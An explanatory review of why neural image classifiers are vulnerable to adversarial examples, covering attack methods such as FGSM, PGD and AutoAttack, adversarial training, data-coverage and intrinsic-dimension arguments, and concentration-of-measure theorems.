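# Why adversarial brittleness in neural networks is hard to fix

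## Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would still give the original answer. In the standard illustration, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, which training tunes on examples) correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After a change to the pixels too faint to see, the same network labels it as a different animal, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in image-recognition networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore,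 Fort and Ganguli, 2026) both still describe the problem as unsolved.

### Images as points, and distances between them

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of 32×32 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the input space. A classifier gives one of the ten labels to every point in that space, including points that look like static to us. An adversarial example lies very near a point that the model classifies correctly, but just across a border between two labels.

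Researchers commonly use two measures of "very near". The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two changes can have almost the same ℓ2 norm but very different ℓ∞ norms. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.73 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Brightening all 3,072 values by 8/255, which a viewer would hardly notice, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 but an ℓ∞ norm of only about 0.03.

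A threat model states what the attacker knows and which changes to the input the attacker may make. A white-box attacker has the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The allowed changes are usually defined by a norm and a perturbation budget, ε, and the attacker may choose any point within distance ε of the original. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight brightness levels. Tests with the ℓ2 norm often use ε = 0.5.

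The budget is a rough substitute for checking what a person would answer. It rules out harmless changes such as shifting the whole picture one pixel sideways, which changes many pixel values by more than 8/255. It also allows some changes that would alter a person's answer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, from a small study with human volunteers, that roughly a tenth of the images that standard attacks produced against their best network no longer fitted their original label.

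Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every allowed change. In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

### Discovery

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) follows the usual account in crediting Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) with the first observation of adversarial examples, a term they coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the network classify $x + r$ as a chosen wrong label $l$, while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size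 of $r$ and the network's error with respect to $l$. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a prominent image-recognition network of the time, labelled a whole column of slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

Szegedy and colleagues reported two results on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, that are hard to attribute to chance. First, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas accuracy was still about 50% under random noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable. Second, the adversarial examples transferred, meaning that those made against one model also fooled another. The researchers split the training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Examples made against the first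 network, scaled up to size 0.1, fooled the second 43% of the time, while random noise of that size caused errors 2.7% of the time. Because the two networks shared no training images, the weakness can't be a quirk of one particular sample.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, dispute the usual starting date for research on adversarial examples. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013 and posted online later, extended this to neural networks and other nonlinear models. They attacked a detector that counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file but can't safely remove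 them, and five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without the detector itself could do nearly as well by using a substitute trained on 100 files, with the target's outputs as labels.

### How many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy extremely rare pockets of the input space, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Others attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that nonlinearity is unnecessary, because even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

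A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w \cdot x$. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the input, the score moves by $w \cdot \eta$. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker raises the score most by changing every value by $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every contribution is then positive, and with $n$ weights of average size $m$ the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

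With 3,072 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If the attacker instead picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical movement is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.09. In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities in the standard way, a movement of 4.8 can change 92% confidence in one class to 92% confidence in the other, while a movement of 0.09 only lowers 92% to 91%. The ratio between the two movements is $\sqrt{n}$, here about 55, and it grows with the size of the image, which is why a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

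The experiments fit the argument. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% wrong when each pixel was changed by 0.25 in the direction set by the classifier's weights, though the digits were still legible. For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and its gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. It made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate at 86.2%, but training on digits altered by the attack reduced it to 17.9%.

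The argument is incomplete because it doesn't explain why training fails to find a less fragile model. The worst possible change in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a model that relied on fewer or smaller weights would be less fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training point.

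### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is only roughly linear, and only over short distances, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh before each one. The update is

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{S}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\right)\right)$$

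where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss, $\delta^t$ the change after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of allowed changes. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a typical step size of 2/255, it runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting change $\delta^0$ within the budget.
2. Run the network on $x + \delta$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 input values.
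3. Keep only the signs, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, and check whether the label has changed.

Suppose one colour value starts at +3/255 and its gradient stays positive. The value goes to +5, then +7, then +9, which the projection cuts to +8. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

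### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a given image that most raises the loss for given weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over images drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the maximum. If the value of the whole expression were close to zero, the attacker could fool the network on very few images using allowed changes.

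Adversarial training approximately minimizes the worst-case loss. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem says that a weight adjustment computed at the true worst case also lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions don't quite hold here, because the networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10 takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

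The inner attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks with a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow set of changes that such attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. PGD has the same weakness in a milder form. The loss it reaches is at most the true maximum, so training minimises an underestimate, and the guarantee in the formula doesn't carry over to the trained network.

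### Why a failed attack proves nothing

One successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at a given image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because it has tried only a few of the allowed changes. If each of the image's 3,072 values can move by up to eight whole brightness levels either way, it has 17 possible settings, and the number of allowed images around a single photograph has 3,780 digits, which is too many to check. Researchers therefore count the images on which their attacks fail. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on some of those images. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

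They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better than PGD, because when they started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This has held up fairly well for networks like theirs. But attacks based on gradients can also fail against networks that are not robust. In the malware experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors, because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary and the attack stopped after a few steps, when the gradient became too small to follow. After Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the attack towards typical harmless files, it evaded the networks far more often.

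Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced a similar failure to the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally uses. The gradient of this loss shrinks as the network's probability for the correct label approaches 1, and eventually the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing which label it predicts. On one published defence, almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

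AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein built in response, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a loss that divides the correct class's lead by a gap between other top scores, so that rescaling has no effect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision border;
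- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because their results can differ widely. One defended network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack but 0.00% under the second. The public version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a reported accuracy of 47.04%, which fell to 44.04% under the four attacks.

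AutoAttack tests every defence with the same attacks at the same settings, so a defence's inventors can't make it look stronger, on purpose or by accident, by tuning the attacks badly. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence. Further testing uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input alters the model's answer.

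### Three questions to keep apart

The linear argument shows how a model with certain weights can fail close to ordinary inputs, but not why training produces such weights. Biggio and colleagues hinted at one possible reason when they remarked that a finite training set provides little evidence about regions where natural data are rare, and so does little to determine the model's output there. On a rival account, networks learn patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

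Adversarial training does not fix brittleness, even though its min-max objective already describes the desired robustness. The obstacle could be too little data, too small a network, too little computation, or a real conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, and each explanation requires different evidence.

Difficulty in measuring whether a defence works can arise without any change in the other two difficulties. A network whose gradients round to zero may still have every adversarial example it had before, but PGD no longer finds them.

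## How much of the input space training data cover

Biggio and colleagues' remark about regions where natural data are rare is the seed of the leading explanation of brittleness, the coverage argument. It has four premises:

1. Training corrects a network's answers only at the training images or, in adversarial training, at attacked versions of them.
2. These images occupy a vanishingly small part of the input space.
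3. Many different functions fit the training images equally well, and most of them give wrong answers somewhere close to a natural image.
4. An attacker doesn't wait to hit such a place by chance but searches for it.

A network with high clean accuracy will usually have errors within the attacker's budget. A simple count shows that the training images occupy a tiny part of the input space, but it doesn't show where the errors are. Most of the difficulty is in showing that some of them are close to natural images.

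### The count

On CIFAR-10, an attacker can usually change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and so can reach every point in a cube of side 16/255 centred on the image. Cubes of that size divide each of the input space's 3,072 axes into about 16 intervals, which makes about 16^3072, or 10^3,699, cubes in total. The 50,000 training images lie in at most 50,000 of them, and even a training set a billion times larger would occupy a negligible fraction.

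Natural images fill only a small part of the cube, because their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, while almost every point in the cube looks like static. But even if natural images varied in only 20 independent ways, each spanning 16 cells, there would be 16^20, or about 10^24, cells, and the training images would occupy at most one in 2 × 10^19 of them.

The count alone can't explain adversarial brittleness, because test images also fall in empty cells and an ordinary network gets about 95% of them right. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) makes a related point about the convex hull of a training set, the smallest region without dents that contains all its points. In more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost surely fall outside the hull, so networks' success on new data can't depend on the data falling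 inside it.

A network can be right in an empty cell, where no training example dictates the answer, because the same weights determine its output everywhere. A linear score on 3,072 inputs has 3,073 adjustable numbers, and 3,073 suitably placed examples fix its value in all 10^3,699 cells. Deep networks are far more flexible, but they also carry over much of what they learn to empty cells. They classify most images correctly after mild random noise is added, even though the noise moves an image into an empty cell just as an attack does.

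### The data manifold

A common explanation for why networks succeed on new images is that natural data lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with comparatively few dimensions inside the input space. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples*, an introduction for hackers, illustrates this with a handwritten 8 from MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. You can shift the digit sideways or up and down, rotate it, enlarge it, or widen only one loop, and it remains an 8. There may be seven to ten independent changes like these. Their combinations form a small patch around the original digit, and the patches join into a surface that has no volume in the 784-dimensional space, just as an ideal sheet of paper has no volume in a room. The number of independent directions along the surface is its intrinsic dimension. This number can vary from place to place, so *A Geometric View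 of Data Complexity* (2024) defines it locally, as the dimension of the piece of surface that contains a given point.

Researchers often estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images. If you double the radius of a search along a curve, you find twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface you find four times as many, and in $d$ dimensions $2^d$ times as many. In high dimensions, therefore, a point's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance. With evenly spread data, the second-nearest neighbour is typically 65% farther away than the nearest in two dimensions, but only 5% farther in twenty. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator that extends this idea to $k$ neighbours:

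$$\frac{1}{\hat d(x)} = \frac{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}$$

Here $\hat d(x)$ is the estimated dimension at image $x$, and $r_j$ is the ℓ2 distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. To get one figure for a dataset, they averaged the inverses of these estimates over the images and inverted the result. They checked the method on artificial pictures of dogs from a generator with 128 input numbers. When they fixed all but ten of these numbers, the estimate was about ten, as expected. For real images, depending on the choice of $k$, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each.

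Pope and colleagues then trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated images. When they raised the intrinsic dimension of the images from 16 to 128, the networks needed more training images to reach a given test error. Enlarging the images from 16×16 to 256×256 pixels at a fixed intrinsic dimension had little or no effect. The exponent 3,072 in the count therefore hardly matters for clean accuracy.

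These estimates may be much too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, from a newer method that uses an image generator trained to remove noise. The paper describes earlier maximum-likelihood estimates, the type that Pope and colleagues used, as severe underestimates. Higher estimates would make coverage even sparser, because with 152 dimensions the count would be 10^183 cells instead of 10^24.

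*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that a robust classifier must be correct both on the manifold and everywhere within ε of it. The region within ε of a 20-dimensional manifold has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, just as a line thickened by a millimetre becomes a three-dimensional tube. At each point, 3,052 independent directions lead off the manifold, and clean training images provide almost no evidence about them. A network can therefore learn to classify points on the manifold correctly and still misclassify many points just beside it.

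Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the amount of data needed depends on the learning method. In some simple settings, a method that guarantees correct answers only within small balls around the training points needs far more data than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The nearest-neighbour rule extends every label outwards until it meets another class, but a network is not guaranteed to do so. Salvatore and colleagues cite a finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples exist on the manifold as well as off it.

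### Distances between classes

Brittleness would be unavoidable if images of different classes were nearly identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from every CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image with a different label. The closest pair in the training set had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212, meaning that the largest difference in any colour value was 54 out of 255 brightness levels. For test images, the smallest distance was 0.220. Attacks usually change each colour value by at most 8 levels, so moving both images in the closest pair towards each other would close only 16 of the 54 levels.

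The other benchmarks gave similar results. The smallest distance between classes in the training set was 0.737 for MNIST (where the usual ε was 0.1), 0.094 for a set of photographed house numbers (0.031) and 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet (0.005). Yang and colleagues had to remove a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures from the house numbers and the ImageNet subset.

They then proved that such separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that every possible image of one class is at least $2r$ from every possible image of any other, and that the classifier chooses the class containing the possible image nearest to the input. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the class of cats and more than $r$ from every other class, so the label doesn't change. With the CIFAR-10 figure, $r$ is about 27 brightness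 levels, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every possible image, while they measured finite datasets. They argue that very close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. But building the classifier in the proof would require knowing every possible image of a cat, for example. Someone with 50,000 training pictures knows only which of them is nearest to a new image, and that picture may well show a different kind of object. The result therefore establishes that a good classifier can exist, but doesn't provide a way to learn it from the available data.

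*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) draws the same distinction. It argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Experiments by Yang and colleagues gave some support for this. The three training methods that produced the most robust networks also left large gaps between training and test accuracy, on both clean and attacked images. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of those methods.

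### The region that a network assigns to a class

A network often gives confident answers where it has seen no data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that piecewise linear networks, which include many image classifiers, almost always make highly confident predictions far enough from the data. Attackers can exploit this weakness directly with meaningless inputs. But those distant inputs may lie outside the range of legal pixel values, so the result doesn't settle how networks behave within that range.

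Salvatore and colleagues studied the cube itself. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all legal images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^{D} : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

To draw a sample, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the network's confidence in $c$, clipping values to the legal range, until the confidence passes 90%. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they collect up to a million samples and measure the dimension of the resulting set of points in two ways.

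The participation ratio depends on how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is their variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure gives 10 when ten variances are equal and all others are zero, and about 1 when one variance is much larger than the rest. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate instead uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so for very large sets this method gives only a lower bound.

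| Model and input | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: natural images | Two-neighbour estimate: network | Two-neighbour estimate: natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 3,072 values | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 3,072 values | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images, 150,528 values | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
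| Ordinary ImageNet network, 150,528 values | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues instead required a similarity score of at least 0.6 between image and caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption that fits them, and white noise scores about 0.25. The samples that reached 0.6 still looked like noise. As a control, the researchers tested a caption of random letters and found that its region's dimensions were statistically indistinguishable from those for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The large size of these regions therefore has little to do with the caption's meaning.

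Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues speak of "exponential misalignment" between networks and people. They propose that it causes adversarial examples, because a region that nearly fills the input space is close to every image in it. They work this out for a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point $x$ to the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ is

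$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The formula follows from the fact that two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, the point misses it by that amount on average. Within the other $d$ directions, the point is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts. In simulations with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

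If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that are lower in dimension and farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from a public leaderboard of robust models. In their plots, dimension clearly falls as robust accuracy rises, though they report no correlation coefficient. The most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, measured by participation ratio. The squared distance from a noise image to the manifold was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. ImageNet networks showed the same two trends. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional manifolds, with participation ratios between 80 and 140, looked like a horse, a dog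 or a deer.

### How far the dimensions can be trusted

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on the choice of starting points. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072, and a finite sample of a million noise images would give about 3,063. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the resulting samples keep the dimension of the noise. This happens in the least robust networks, where the distance travelled is close to zero. The measurement shows that such a network will classify almost any noise image as a cat after a slight adjustment, but it provides little independent evidence about the shape of the region, and the method itself produces part of the correlation between dimension and distance.

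In an earlier study with two of the same authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of another class instead of noise. They laid a random flat slice through the image and searched only within that slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. Two flat sets generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the surrounding space, as two planes do in a room and two lines don't. The slices needed fewer than 72 dimensions to hit a class, which implies class regions of more than 3,000 dimensions. A large estimate therefore doesn't require starting from noise. But this estimate reflects how wide the region appears from the starting image, so it isn't a pure count of directions either.

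The same study also found the opposite relationship between dimension and robustness. Among wide residual networks of eleven sizes, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and to corruptions such as blur. Larger training sets also raised the dimension, from low values with 250 images to nearly 3,072 with all 50,000 images plus artificially varied copies. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because these networks hadn't undergone adversarial training and a network that resists random noise may still be vulnerable to attack. But it is hard to regard high dimension as a general sign of fragility if more data and better generalisation also produce it.

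The human side of the comparison is even weaker. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything that a network would confidently call a cat with photographs of cats, which are only a small part of what a person would call a cat. People still recognise a cat under faint noise, and adding noise with $d$ independent directions to a dataset gives it at least $d$ dimensions, a fact that Pope and colleagues used. People would also recognise a slightly shrunken cat inside a border of static. On a 32×32 image, a border three pixels wide contains 1,044 values that can vary freely. A fair human counterpart to the network's perceptual manifold would therefore have far more than 20 dimensions, perhaps all 3,072, though its volume could still be tiny compared with the network's. Estimates for photographs alone also vary widely. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class,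 while Salvatore and colleagues give about 10. With the higher figure, the network's dimension is 12 times that of the photographs, rather than 300 times.

In the ellipsoid formula, distance depends as much on a region's size as on its dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1, for example, has an expected squared distance of about 468 from a random point, not much less than the 512 between two random points. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, whereas a change of 8/255 to every colour value has an ℓ2 norm of only 1.74. The toy model explains why a random point is much closer to a large region than to a small one, but the distance it gives is still larger than the usual attack budget.

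The correlation across the 18 networks could easily arise without dimension being the cause. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its answers fixed under small changes, which could both improve robustness and shrink the set of noise-like images that the network classifies confidently. The 90% confidence threshold also selects a more extreme set of images in a robust network, because robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident on photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident. Individual networks also fit the trend loosely. One with a robust accuracy of 43% had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost the same as the ordinary network with a robust accuracy of zero. To establish that dimension is the cause, someone would have to lower it directly, without adversarial training, and see whether robustness improved.

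The measurements are good evidence that sparse data leave a network's behaviour unconstrained over most of the input space. They don't explain why errors are so close to correctly classified images. The gaps between CIFAR-10 classes are wide enough for a network to keep every error at least 27 brightness levels away from the photographs, but trained networks have errors within eight levels. One possible explanation is concentration of measure, the tendency of almost all points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set that isn't extremely small.

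## Theorems on how close errors lie to ordinary inputs

Concentration of measure is easiest to see on a sphere. On a globe of radius 1, a polar cap covering 1% of the surface is far from most places, and its edge is 1.37 from the equator, measured along the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the edge of a 1% cap is only 0.042 from the equator. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates, a typical one has a size of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A point far from the equator needs one unusually large coordinate, and few points have one. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator for any choice of pole.

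Suppose the cap contains the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The cap and all points within 0.084 of it make up 2% of the surface on the globe, but 99% in 3,072 dimensions. An attacker who can move any input by 0.084 can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to 99%. This is a small move, since two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Arranging the errors differently would only help the attacker, because a cap has fewer points near it than any other set of the same size (the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere).

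The argument requires a non-zero error rate and inputs that are spread evenly over a high-dimensional space. The second condition is doubtful for photographs.

### A flat boundary in Gaussian noise

Researchers know the spread exactly when they create it themselves, by adding random noise to a single image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which shifts each colour value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then

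$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate under noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise as a whole has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, which can be much greater.

| Dimensions | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
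|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 39 | 0.23 |

On an ImageNet photograph, this noise typically shifts each value by about 25 brightness levels, yet the model misclassifies the result only once in a hundred tries. As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, almost none of the random change moves the image toward the boundary. An attacker who aims straight at the boundary needs a change of length only 0.23, which is less than a sixth of a brightness level per value when spread evenly over all 150,528 values. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the usual ℓ2 limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, the model's error rate under the same noise would have to fall to about 3 in ten million.

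Because real networks have curved boundaries, Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the noise level and the distance to that error were related roughly as the formula predicts, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

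The formula can be far off for a single image. An ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted as a success, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

Ford and colleagues also give a bound that holds for an error region of any shape, not only one with a flat boundary. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and says that, for error rates μ below one half, at least half of an image's noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The bound holds for any trained network because the noise has exactly the distribution that the theorem assumes. However, it applies to the noisy copies and not to the clean image at their centre, so a network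 could in principle be correct everywhere near the clean image and make its errors farther out. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues behaves somewhat like this. It resists small changes, but under noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to threshold the pixel values, which suits black-and-white digits.

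The formula relates adversarial examples to errors on noisy images, but it doesn't explain why networks make those errors. Training on noisy images doesn't eliminate them. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset for which the argument works without added noise. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere the point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a version of PGD that kept each altered input on its original sphere, so that it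 was still a valid member of its class. From random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem limits how far away the errors can be. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

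$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For $n = 500$, this limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at one in ten million, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles it. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum possible at that rate.

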